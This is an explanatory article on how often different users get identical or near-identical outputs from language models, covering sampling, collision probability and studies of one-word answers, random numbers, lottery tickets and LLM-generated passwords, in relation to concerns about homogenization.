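# How often different users get the same output from a generative model, and what this shows about homogenization

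## How a chatbot can give two users the same answer

A generative language model is a program that produces text in response to a written request, or prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. Many requests, such as those for a product name or a story's opening line, have many acceptable answers. Even so, two people who separately make the same request sometimes get the same text, or the same idea in different words. For example, nine participants in a brainstorming experiment with ChatGPT independently submitted a toy with the same name.

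A collision here means two outputs, drawn independently for two users or two fresh sessions, that match under some stated rule. Researchers study collisions because they worry about homogenization, a loss of variety across texts or across people. If millions of people take their ideas from one model, and it keeps producing the same few, those people may come to write and think more alike. A single collision is weak evidence of this, because two people who ask for the capital of France should get the same answer, and strangers often give their dogs the same name without using a model.

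### Drawing a reply one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The service then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats both steps on the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end.

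OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". OpenAI explains that because several continuations are plausible, replies contain some randomness, and the same question may get different answers at different times.

Even with that randomness, two users can often get the same word. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "right" a probability of 70 percent, "around" 20 percent and "back" 10 percent. Two users who reach this point will get the same word 54 percent of the time, mostly because both get "right" (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Matches are common when one word is much more likely than the others, but would be rare if a thousand words were equally likely.

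The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the most likely token had a 90 percent probability at every step, the reply made up entirely of those tokens would come up in 59 percent of draws if it were five tokens long, and in about three draws out of 100,000 if it were a hundred tokens long. Short answers can therefore easily repeat word for word, but long ones can do so only if the most likely token has a probability close to 100 percent at nearly every step. At 99 percent per step, the hundred-token reply would come up more than a third of the time. Once two replies differ, the model computes each later token from different text, so the wording tends to diverge further, though both replies may still express the same idea.

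Two users who send the same prompt to the same model in fresh sessions are thus like two people rolling the same loaded die. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) formalize this as drawing two complete responses independently from the distribution over everything that could follow a fixed prompt. They add that the draws are independent only if the prompt is fixed. If a researcher picks a prompt at random and does not record it, a first reply about dragons makes it likely that the second is also about dragons, because the prompt probably mentioned them. To measure the model's own contribution to the similarity, researchers therefore have to compare replies to the same prompt and analyze different prompts separately.

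This process does not pass one user's reply to another, although services do save some of their work between requests. When many prompts begin with the same text, OpenAI's servers keep the intermediate calculations for that beginning and reuse them, a technique called prompt caching. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that the model still generates a new response each time, that identical requests may produce different outputs, and that organizations do not share caches. One person's text might affect another's more slowly, through training. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the company may train its models on conversations unless the user opts out. Such training would shift the probabilities for everyone who uses the later model, rather than copy one user's reply to another.

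Collisions within one model also differ from agreement between models. If one person asks ChatGPT and another asks Claude, the two replies come from different distributions. They may still match, because developers train on overlapping text and use similar methods. But a model could constantly repeat answers that no other model tends to give, and two models could share a most common answer that neither gives very often. For people who all use the same model, within-model repetition, the similarity among that model's outputs, is the relevant measure. Agreement between models matters to them mainly when they consider whether switching to a competitor would help.

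### How training and settings shape the probabilities

Training sets the probabilities in several stages. In the first, which OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* calls pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a large amount of internet text. The resulting base model continues a text the way similar texts continue in its training data, which does not make it a reliable assistant. Given a request for a poem, it may write a poem or three more requests for poems, because web pages contain lists of writing exercises.

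Developers then tune the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on example prompts paired with the answers they want. Skobelev and colleagues explain that SFT minimizes the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives to each token of the example answers. This penalty is close to zero when *q* is close to one, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. If the examples contain several different answers to the same prompt, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the data, so in principle SFT on varied examples teaches the model to vary its answers.

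Preference tuning makes a chatbot more likely to give answers that people, or a scoring model that stands in for them, judge to be better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically fit a scoring model to people's comparisons of answers, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate scoring model and adjusts the chatbot directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A rater who compares two replies to one prompt does not see what other users received, so an answer can earn a high rating however often the model has given it before.

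After training, sampling settings can still change the odds. Temperature is a number by which the software divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the invented example stays at 70, 20 and 10 percent. At 0.5 it becomes roughly 91, 7 and 2 percent, and at 2 it becomes 52, 28 and 20 percent. Close to zero, the service draws the most probable token nearly every time. Another setting, top-p, limits which tokens can be drawn. According to *Inference parameters and sampling*, a guide from Together AI, a company that hosts models, the service sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together reach *p*, and draws from that set. With *p* at 0.9, it would keep "right" and "around" and would never draw "back". The set is smaller when a few tokens hold most of the probability and larger when it is spread over many.

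Most people who use a chatbot never adjust temperature or top-p, and some recent models give developers little or no control over them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave both settings out of their requests because the model does not support them. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the Amazon cloud service's page for Anthropic's model, allows only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99. Two people who reach such a model the same way therefore cannot rely on different settings to give them different answers.

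### Where real users differ from repeated draws

To measure collisions, a researcher can send one prompt to one model many times, each time in a fresh session. Real users usually word their requests differently, and a model in a commercial service also works from a lot of text besides the user's new message. According to OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching, the text before a new message can include a hidden system message with OpenAI's own instructions, definitions of the tools the model may use, the application developer's instructions, and the conversation so far.

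Everyone who uses the same application works under the same developer's instructions, which makes their prompts more alike. Chat history makes prompts differ because it belongs to one conversation. A person who has spent an hour discussing medieval castles will probably get different toy names than someone who has just opened the program. Memory has a similar effect, since it carries details from earlier conversations into new ones. Custom instructions are standing requests, about tone for instance, that a user writes once and the service applies to every chat. Users can also build and share their own versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Service terms* call GPTs, each with instructions from its builder. Two people using different GPTs may type the same sentence but send the model quite different prompts.

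The answer also depends on the version of the model, which a user may not know. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in July 2026 the name "gpt-5.6" was an alias that sent requests to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. A provider can in principle point such an alias at another model later, so two requests made under the same name months apart may reach different models. New versions can also differ in style. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 Astra describes the model as more concise and direct by default than its predecessors.

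Each of these differences means that two users draw from different distributions. Matches should usually become less frequent, but it is hard to predict by how much. Suppose one person's prompt gives a certain toy name a probability of 60 percent, and another person's prompt, with different wording and a different chat history, gives it 50 percent. Both will still receive that name 30 percent of the time. If the most likely answer changes with the wording, matches could almost disappear. Repeated draws from one fixed prompt measure the model cleanly, but showing how much of the effect reaches people who phrase their requests in their own way requires separate evidence.

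### What providers tell their customers

Providers have told customers for years that different users may get matching outputs. In the ChatGPT terms that took effect on January 1, 2026, OpenAI writes that "output may not be unique and other users may receive similar output", and attributes this to the nature of its services and of artificial intelligence generally. OpenAI assigns each user whatever rights it has in that user's output, but not in other users' output. If two companies receive the same slogan, OpenAI assigns each company any rights it has in that company's copy, but none in the other's.

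OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, contain the same statement, and OpenAI gives business customers a matching warning in its services agreement. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' legal terms, quotes a very similar clause from xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot.

In its March 2023 terms, which were more explicit than the current ones, OpenAI (2023) warned that its services might generate "the same or similar output" for someone else. It gave the example of a user who asks "What color is the sky?" and is told "The sky is blue", the same response that other users get to similar questions. The current terms omit this example. It was a reassuring choice because a question with one obvious answer doesn't call for variety. Requests for a name, a plot or an argument are harder cases, because many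 answers would do and users may assume that theirs was made for them.

These clauses show that a provider considers matching output a normal possibility. They give no rate, and because they are meant to limit what a customer can claim, a company would have reason to include them even if matches were very rare.

### The argument in five premises

Two users can get the same answer, but concluding from this that chatbots homogenize what people make and think requires five premises. The evidence for each follows in this order.

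1. **Outputs for independent users match often.** This is a matter of counting, once there is a rule for what counts as a match.

2. **They match more often than a fair comparison would lead one to expect.** People repeat one another too, so a raw count needs a baseline. The premise does not hold everywhere: on a set of programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues found some models whose solutions varied more than those of human programmers.

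3. **Tuning is responsible.** The claim is that base models have more variety and that SFT, preference tuning or both remove it. If this turned out to be false, the loss of variety could still be real, but developers would have to look elsewhere for a remedy.

4. **The matching survives the settings and prompts of real use.** A high rate in the laboratory would matter much less if ordinary differences in wording, history and settings were enough to dissolve it.

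5. **It narrows what people create and believe.** Users reject suggestions, rewrite them and mix them with ideas of their own. Repetitive output harms variety only so far as it gets through all that into the stories people publish, the products they design or the opinions they hold.

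## Defining and measuring a collision

To test the first premise, that independent users often get matching outputs, a researcher needs a rule for what counts as a match and a measure of how often matches occur. The choice of rule can greatly change the result. In one list of fifty passwords from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one pair matches under a strict rule and 158 pairs match under a looser one.

### Exact, near and idea collisions

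An exact collision is a pair of outputs that match character for character. A computer can find these without judging meaning, but exact matching misses pairs that most people would call the same. For example, a list of passwords from Google's Gemini 3 Flash contains two that differ only by an extra character at the end of one.

A near collision is a pair of outputs that share most of their wording. To count these, a researcher has to choose a measure of overlap and a cut-off, such as 90 percent of the words in common, and no cut-off is obviously right.

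An idea collision is a pair of outputs with the same central idea, whatever the wording. Two people who ask for a business idea might both get a subscription box for houseplants, one in a single sentence and the other in a page of bullet points. Somebody has to judge whether the ideas match. For *NoveltyBench* (2025), a test of how varied models' outputs are, researchers asked annotators whether two outputs would give a user distinct value. They used 1,000 of the labeled pairs to train a smaller language model to make the same judgment, which then sorted outputs into groups. The score is the number of groups among a given number of outputs.

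Sorting outputs into groups works only if two outputs that match a third also match each other. But a plan for a seed box may resemble both a plan for a houseplant box and a plan for a vegetable box, although those two have little in common. A grouping program has to split these plans somewhere. Counting matching pairs avoids the problem by judging each pair separately.

### Collision probability and the effective number of answers

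The collision probability, *C*, is the chance that two independent outputs to the same prompt match. For exact matches, it follows from the probabilities of the possible outputs. If an output has probability *p*, two users both receive it with probability *p* × *p*, and adding up these squares for all possible outputs gives

*C* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

For the earlier example of "right", "around" and "back", *C* is 0.54.

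The effective number of answers is 1/*C*, the number of equally likely answers that would collide at the same rate. A fair die has a *C* of 1/6 and an effective number of 6. The three continuations have an effective number of only 1.9 because one is much more likely than the others. Ecologists use the same quantity, called Simpson diversity, to describe the variety of species in a habitat.

For *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, the security company Irregular sent the prompt "Please generate a password" to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 50 fresh conversations. It reached the model through Amazon's cloud service, at a temperature of 0.7 and without the system prompt that the Claude apps add. Irregular reports 30 distinct passwords, one of which came up 18 times, and prints the full list. A recount confirms both figures. Three other passwords appear twice each, and the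 remaining 26 appear once.

Fifty outputs form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. The most common password produces 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 matching pairs, and the three that appear twice add one each, for a total of 156. *C* is therefore 156 / 1,225, or about 0.127, and the effective number is about 8. The list has 30 distinct passwords, but two conversations matched about as often as if the model had chosen among eight equally likely ones.

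Squaring the observed shares and adding them up would give a higher figure, 0.145, because that method includes comparisons of each output with itself, which always match. Skobelev and colleagues also avoid this error by counting only pairs of different people when they estimate how often survey respondents agree.

### How matches multiply with the number of users

Because *n* users form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of matching pairs is *C* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the expected number of matching pairs. The table compares the rate from Irregular's list with a much lower one.

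| Users | Pairs | Expected matches if *C* = 0.127 | Expected matches if *C* = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 45 | 6 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 156 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 64,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | about 6.4 million | 50 |

The same arithmetic explains the birthday paradox. Two strangers have about a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday, but 23 people form 253 pairs, so at least one shared birthday is more likely than not.

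For an individual user, the expected number of other users with the same answer, *C* × (*n* − 1), is more relevant. If *C* is one in a million and there are 10,000 users, the expected number of matching pairs is about 50, but each user has only about a 1 percent chance of matching anyone else. A story about two people who received the same text from a service with millions of users is therefore consistent with a very low collision probability.

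Pair counts can also make repetition seem more widespread than it is, since 18 people who share one password form 153 pairs. In Irregular's list, 24 of the 50 conversations produced a password that also appeared in another.

### Why long texts almost never match verbatim

Suppose that two replies have a 95 percent chance of matching at each token, given that they have matched so far. The chance that they match for an entire 200-token passage is 0.95^200, or about 3.5 in 100,000.

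Agreement of 95 percent per token is high, since it requires the most likely token to have a probability of about 97 percent at a typical step. Even so, the two replies would diverge after about 20 tokens on average. They may still express the same ideas, so a lack of exact matches among a thousand essays is almost no evidence of variety. Skobelev and colleagues found that exact matches between whole computer programs were too rare to estimate, so they compared the programs' structure instead.

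### Similarity scores in place of exact matches

Structural comparison scores each pair of outputs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. *C* then becomes the average score across pairs of independent outputs. Exact matching is the special case in which every score is either 0 or 1.

Skobelev and colleagues measure the similarity of two programs by representing each as a tree of its operations and counting the fewest insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into the other. They divide this count by the total number of elements in both trees and subtract the result from 1. Two people's solutions to an exercise about divisors had 34 elements each and were two edits apart, so their score was 1 − 2/68, or 0.97.

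Partial scores are especially useful when the boundaries between answers are arbitrary. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on the mathematics of these measures, gives the example of a habitat with three unrelated species that make up 10, 30 and 60 percent of the population. Biologists then reclassify the largest species as two species of 30 percent each. If they treat the new species as completely different, the effective number (1/*C*) rises from 2.2 to 3.6, although nothing in the habitat has changed. If they give the two a similarity of 0.9, it rises only to 2.3. The same problem arises when a model expresses one idea in two wordings, which a good similarity score would treat as nearly one answer.

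However, unrelated outputs must score close to 0, or the effective number will be too low. Many researchers use embedding similarity, which scores how alike two texts are by comparing the lists of numbers that a model assigns to them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that two replies to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Suppose a model chose evenly among 100 different ideas, and every pair of different ideas scored 0.7. *C* would be 0.703, and the effective number would be 1.4 instead of 100. An average embedding similarity of 0.7 therefore does not mean a 70 percent chance of a match.

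### Comparing a model with people

Researchers can make the comparison that the second premise requires with the collision ratio, *R*, which is the model's collision probability divided by the comparison population's. In an invented example, two names that a model suggests for a dog match 12 percent of the time, and two names chosen by owners match 3 percent of the time. *R* is 4, and the model's effective number of names is about 8, compared with about 33 for the owners. An *R* above 1 means that the model varies too little compared with the population, and an *R* below 1 means that it varies more.

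*R* has an upper limit that depends on the population. *C* can't exceed 1, so if two people agree half the time, even a model that always gives the same answer has an *R* of only 2. The limit is often lower for embedding similarity. If two people's texts score 0.7 on average, *R* can't exceed 1.43, and a value of 1.1 might reflect a substantial loss of variety. Ratios from studies with different rules for a match are therefore not comparable.

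*R* also does not depend on what the answers are. If a model and a group of people each spread their choices evenly over ten names, *R* is 1 even if the two lists have no name in common.

### Four hard cases

*C* and *R* are informative about homogenization only for prompts with many acceptable answers. For a question with one right answer, such as 7 times 8, a reliable model has a *C* of 1 and an effective number of 1. *R* can also exceed 1 just because the model makes fewer mistakes than people do. If 80 percent of people get a harder sum right and the rest make scattered mistakes, two people agree about 64 percent of the time, so a model that is always right has an *R* of nearly 1.6.

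When users ask for a random number from 1 to 100, a researcher must choose whether to compare the model with a fair draw or with people, who have favorite numbers. A fair draw has a *C* of 0.01, so 50 users of a perfect generator should still produce about 12 matching pairs. If the model's *C* were 0.02 and people's were 0.03, again with invented figures, *R* would be 2 against the fair draw and 0.67 against people. The fair draw is the right baseline for a user who wants to hold a raffle, and people are the right baseline for a researcher who wants to simulate human choices.

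Two essays that argue for the abolition of school uniforms may share hardly any sentences. They count as an idea collision if the rule compares only theses, but may not if it also requires the same main reason. Broader categories always produce more matches, because merging two answers with probabilities *p* and *q* into one raises *C* by 2*pq*. If essays can only be for or against uniforms, *C* is at least 0.5 for any group of writers, human or machine. A high rate of shared theses therefore means little until the researcher has applied the same rule to essays by people.

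Passwords that share only a pattern fit none of the definitions. Irregular also gave its prompt to GPT-5.2 in 50 runs. The model usually offered several passwords at once, so Irregular listed the first from each reply. Only one pair in that list matches exactly, but 18 of the 50 passwords begin with the same eight characters. That is half of each password or less, too little for a near collision, and a password has no central idea to compare. A researcher can still count a shared eight-character opening as a match, as long as they state the rule. Under that rule, GPT-5.2's list has 158 matching pairs and a *C* of 0.129, almost the same as Claude's rate for exact matches. Claude's rate rises to 0.28. The exact rule suits a user who wants a password that nobody else has received, while the looser one is better for testing whether the model often reuses one template.

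### Rare answers and small samples

Because *C* squares each probability, rare answers barely affect it. An answer with a 1 percent probability adds 0.0001, while one with a 50 percent probability adds 0.25. A model can therefore lose most of its unusual answers without any rise in *C*. *The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) makes the same point about habitats: if rare species die out and the rest become more evenly distributed, measures that emphasize common species can show diversity increasing. Suppose a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time, three others 10 percent each, and ten more 1 percent each. After an update, it gives only the first four answers, 25 percent each. The number of possible answers falls from 14 to 4, but the effective number rises from 2.6 to 4.

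Counting every possible answer would capture this loss, but samples rarely allow it. In *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013) showed that a soil sample of 26,079 bacteria from 2,880 species was consistent with communities of 10,000, 100,000 or a million species, because a sample contains almost no information about how many very rare species there are. In simulations, a standard estimator even ranked two communities in the wrong order, giving one nearly ten times as many species as the other when the other actually had twenty times more. Haegeman and colleagues found that Simpson diversity, which is 1/*C*, could be estimated much more reliably because it depends mainly on the common species.

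The same problem arises with language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) asked each of several models 1,000 times to describe an application of language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most distinct answers in the sample, but Mistral 7B, a small older model, had the highest estimated total including unseen answers. Given what Haegeman and colleagues found, that estimate is weak evidence that Mistral 7B can actually give more distinct answers than Claude.

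Variety is often reported as the share of distinct outputs, but this share usually falls as the sample grows, because later outputs have more earlier ones to repeat. In Irregular's list of 50 passwords, 60 percent are distinct. Ten picked at random from the list would include 7.3 distinct ones on average, or 73 percent, while the expected share of matching pairs would still be 0.127. GitGuardian's *The bot fingerprint detecting LLM passwords*, a larger test by another security company, collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models and found only 35 percent distinct for Claude Opus 4.6. Different prompts or settings probably contributed along with the larger sample, since all of GitGuardian's Opus passwords began with a lowercase letter, while 30 of Irregular's began with a capital.

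Estimates of *C* are rough when the sample is small. Claude's most common password appeared 18 times in 50 draws, so its true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 50 percent. The square of that probability makes up most of *C*, so the effective number could be as low as 4 or as high as 17. Rates based on a handful of matches are even less certain. GPT-5.2's list contained one exact match, a rate that implies about 16 matching pairs among 200 passwords, but GitGuardian found no repeats in its samples from the GPT-5 family.

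### The birthday test for image generators

Researchers used collisions to look for missing variety before chatbots became popular. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network generates images from random numbers and a second tries to tell them from real images. The first network is trained on feedback from the second. The images looked realistic, but researchers suspected mode collapse, in which a model concentrates its output on one or a few results although many others would be acceptable. They could not check for this by eye because it would have meant looking through hundreds of thousands of images.

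Arora and Zhang used the birthday calculation in reverse, estimating the number of possible images from how often duplicates appear. If a generator has *N* equally likely images, a duplicate becomes likely in a batch of about √*N*, so frequent duplicates in batches of size *s* suggest that *N* is roughly *s*². They generated a batch, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, checked those pairs for duplicates by eye, and repeated the process.

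Arora and Zhang trained two of the GANs on photographs of celebrities' faces, and a batch of about 400 images from either one contained a duplicate at least half the time. They concluded that these generators could produce fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces, less variety than in the training photographs. A third GAN needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which suggested about a million faces. For a GAN trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles, batches of 50 were enough for cars and frogs, while airplanes and birds took 500. The duplicates looked quite different from the closest training images, so memorization did not explain the repetition.

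The duplicates were near collisions, since two generated images almost never match in every pixel, and the results depended on people's ability to recognize them. Arora and Zhang found the test hard to apply to another type of generator, whose faces were too blurry to compare. Borji's *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), a review of such tests, points out that the step from *s* to *s*² also assumes that all images are equally likely. Arora and Zhang acknowledged that a generator might produce one image 10 percent of the time and draw the rest from a huge number of others. Twenty images would then probably include a duplicate, and the effective number could not exceed 100, however many images the generator could produce. They argued that concentrating so heavily on one image would itself be a failure of training.

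## How often short answers repeat exactly

One-word answers are the easiest way to test the first premise, because exact matching is enough to compare them. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." to 105 models from more than twenty developers. Each model got each prompt eight times, each time in a fresh conversation with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1.0. A program then removed capitalization and punctuation, merged plurals and spelling variants, and counted identical answers.

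In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of the models' answers. "Sahara" made up 99 percent of the answers for deserts, "oak" 95 percent for trees and "hammer" 95 percent for tools. The top answer's share was 58 percent in the median category and lowest for virtues, where "honesty" led with 23 percent. One prompt asked for any word at all. "Serendipity" made up 372 of the 816 replies, or 46 percent, and the runner-up, "apple", made up 44 replies.

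### From a pool of models to the users of one

These shares pool many models, whereas the repeat rate for two people who use the same chatbot depends on that chatbot alone. The pooled shares still bound how often two answers from the pool match. If the most common answer has a share *s*, two random draws both produce it with probability *s*², so *C* is at least *s*². *C* also can't exceed *s*, because the second user has at most a chance of *s* of receiving the same answer as the first. Across the pool, *C* is therefore between 0.90 and 0.95 for trees and between 0.21 and 0.46 for the free choice of a word.

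This calculation assumes that each user's model is picked at random separately. If both users get the same randomly picked model, they match at least as often on average, because the average of the squares of several numbers is never smaller than the square of their average. Suppose there are two models, one that always outputs "oak" and one that outputs it half the time. Two users whose models are picked separately both get "oak" 56 percent of the time (0.75 squared). If they share a model, both get "oak" every time with the first model and a quarter of the time with the second, which averages to 63 percent. So, averaged over the models in the census, two users of the same model should get the same tree at least 90 percent of the time.

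A low pooled share is weak evidence about how often any one model repeats itself. "Diamond" made up only 30 percent of the gemstone answers, but that could happen even if each model always named the same stone and the models differed from one another. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit in all eight runs, while most other models usually answered "cheddar" and "apple". Its users therefore get the same answers as each other, even though those answers are less conventional.

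Parikh reports each model's self-distinctness, the number of different answers it gives divided by the number of runs. With eight runs, a model that never changes its answer has the minimum, 12.5 percent. The table gives the lowest match rate that some of these averages allow. For example, if a model gives two different answers in eight runs, matches are rarest when each answer appears four times, which leaves 12 matching pairs of runs out of 28.

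| Model | Self-distinctness | Average number of different answers in eight runs | Lowest average match rate this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 62% | 5.0 | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 45% | 3.6 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21% | 1.7 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 1.6 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 1.4 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 1.2 | 89% |

Eight runs are few, but a second study with more runs per prompt also found that short answers often repeat. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things such as a random number, a color, an animal or the result of a coin flip, in four languages. Most models answered each prompt 30 times, and the most expensive ones 15 times. In the median combination of model, task and language, the most common answer made up 71 percent of responses, so two users would match at least half the time. In 2,040 of about 6,570 combinations,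 the model gave the same answer in every run. Qwen3-Max, for example, always answered 42 when asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100.

Identical answers could also occur if a service stored the model's first reply and sent it out again. Stored replies should arrive almost instantly, and Bruckner found none that did. The study left out models that can't answer without first writing out intermediate reasoning, which excludes some leading chatbots.

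### Differences between models and releases

Parikh uses answer-choice surprisal to measure how much a model's answers differ from other models' answers. An answer's surprisal is −log₂ of its share among all the other models' answers, so it scores 1 bit if half of them match it and 2 bits if a quarter do. "Oak" scores less than 0.1 bits. Parikh adds one to every count so that an answer no other model gave gets a high score instead of an infinite one, then averages the scores over all of a model's answers.

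Surprisal scores range from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4. No other model gave 32 percent of Phi-4's answers, although some of those were mistakes, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. A model can score high because it varies its answers widely, as Phi-4 does, or because it repeats an unusual one, as Claude Fable 5 does with "gouda". Only varied answers make two users of the same model less likely to get the same output. Across the census, the correlation between surprisal and self-distinctness is 0.85.

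Models that hobbyists and small companies had tuned to play characters averaged 2.50 bits, compared with 1.54 for models from the leading American developers and 1.59 for models from Chinese labs. Part of that gap comes from wider sampling, since the gap shrinks when the requested temperature is zero. Reasoning seems to make answers more conventional. Of 25 models that let users turn it off, 22 gave more conventional answers at their default reasoning setting than with reasoning off.

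Newer models do not consistently give more uniform answers. OpenAI's fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google's from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anthropic's fell to the bottom of the ranking with Claude Opus 4.5, but two later releases, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rose to 1.76 and 1.98. Parikh found a slight decline across six major developers (*p* = 0.042), but it was not statistically significant when small models were compared only with small ones and large models only with large ones (*p* = 0.42).

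DeepSeek built its March 2025 release and v3.2 on the same base model, but the March release gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in 7. How much a model repeats itself therefore depends partly on what its developer does after the first stage of training.

Switching to a competitor's model often doesn't help a user who wants a different answer. Even when models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the second most common. When a model gave a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91 percent of the time.

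### The one-word instruction, common words and human habits

Asking for a single word might itself push a model toward the obvious choice, so Parikh repeated the test without that instruction and counted the first answer each reply settled on. "Oak" went from 94 to 95 percent of answers, "rose" from 93 to 85, and "blue" from 81 to 77. Names of people were an exception. "Picasso" was the most common painter when the models had to answer in one word, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common when they could write freely.

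A preference for common words does not seem to explain the repetition. The models' top answer was also the most common word in ordinary English among their answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in ordinary English frequency among the 122 different words the models picked. A program that drew from the same answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary English would choose the models' favorite 12 percent of the time on average, while the models chose it 63 percent of the time.

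People have favorites too, so the second premise requires a human baseline. Psychologists have published lists of what American undergraduates wrote when asked to name members of a category, and 20 of those categories overlap with the census. Parikh compared the models' answers with the first one each student gave. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the top answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers, compared with 36 percent of the students'.

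For trees, 31 percent of the students named "oak" first. By the limits above, two students would match at most 31 percent of the time and two draws from the models at least 90 percent of the time, so *R* is at least 2.9. Pooling the models can't explain the difference, because two users of the same model match at least as often, on average, as two users of randomly chosen models.

The models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. "Orange" was the first fruit that 14 percent of the students named, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. Countries were the clearest exception to the general pattern, because 66 percent of the students named the United States, while the models' answers varied among Japan, France, Canada and others.

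The comparison is inexact. The students listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave one, and the shared categories tend to have stronger favorites than the census as a whole. The students were also a narrow group, surveyed around 2004. A broader population would probably give more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

### Random numbers and lottery tickets

When users ask for a random choice, the rate of repeated answers can be compared with what chance would produce. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test that gave one model each of several such requests 200 times. The model chose 7 for 97 percent of its picks from 1 to 10, 42 for 78 percent of its picks from 1 to 100, and heads for 85 percent of its coin flips. People also favor 7, but much less strongly. In survey results cited in *3, 7, 14, 17,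 42* (2026), 28.4 percent of 1,770 people chose it when asked for a number between 0 and 9.

Six models asked for lottery numbers repeated the same tickets far more often than chance would predict. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked each model 200 times for six different numbers from 1 to 49, dividing the requests equally among four wordings. There are 13,983,816 possible tickets, so 200 random draws would have about a 1 in 700 chance of containing any repeat. GPT-5.6 Luna produced only eight different tickets, and 101 of its 200 replies contained the same one: 7, 14, 22, 31, 38, 46. Each model's most common ticket made up between 22.5 and 68 percent of its valid replies.

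Two people who asked GPT-5.6 Luna for a lottery ticket, each using one of the four wordings at random, would both get its most common ticket about a quarter of the time. Compared with a fair draw, *R* is at least 3.6 million. If that ticket won a shared jackpot, everyone who played it would split the money.

Żatuchin, who runs a company that sells measurements of AI answers, did not check whether the services had stored and reused replies. Such reuse is unlikely for Luna, since OpenAI says it generates a new response each time. The result also fits Bruckner's, where response times gave no sign of stored replies.

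### Passwords with no repeats but familiar parts

Passwords should be unpredictable, so any repeat is a failure. Among the 40 models GitGuardian tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest share of distinct passwords, at 35 percent. The Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download, reached 50 to 60 percent.

The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, but their passwords were far from random. "7!" appeared in 52 percent of GPT-5.2's passwords, and "vQ7!mZ" in 6 percent. Llama 3.3 70B put "Gx#8dL" into 96 percent of its passwords. An attacker who knows these patterns can try likely combinations first, even against a password that no other user has received.

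To find out how many people use such passwords, GitGuardian calculated how likely each character was to follow the one before it in each model's passwords. It then compared those patterns with 34 million passwords found on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. The company classified about 28,000 of them, or one in 1,200, as generated by a language model, and concluded that the problem "is not widespread".

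The count could be too high or too low. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary password in 1,200 would produce 28,000 hits even if no model had generated any of them. But GitGuardian used strict thresholds and left out xAI's models, whose passwords look too much like weak human ones, so it probably missed some. It also saw only passwords that people had exposed in public code. The search is still a useful correction to the laboratory rates, because a model can repeat itself constantly without much effect if few people use it to generate passwords.

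### Lists of brands and titles of stories

A test closer to everyday use seems to contradict these findings. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the marketing research company SparkToro had hundreds of volunteers run prompts for product recommendations 2,961 times on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. ChatGPT and Google's AI search each had less than a 1 in 100 chance of returning the same list of brands twice.

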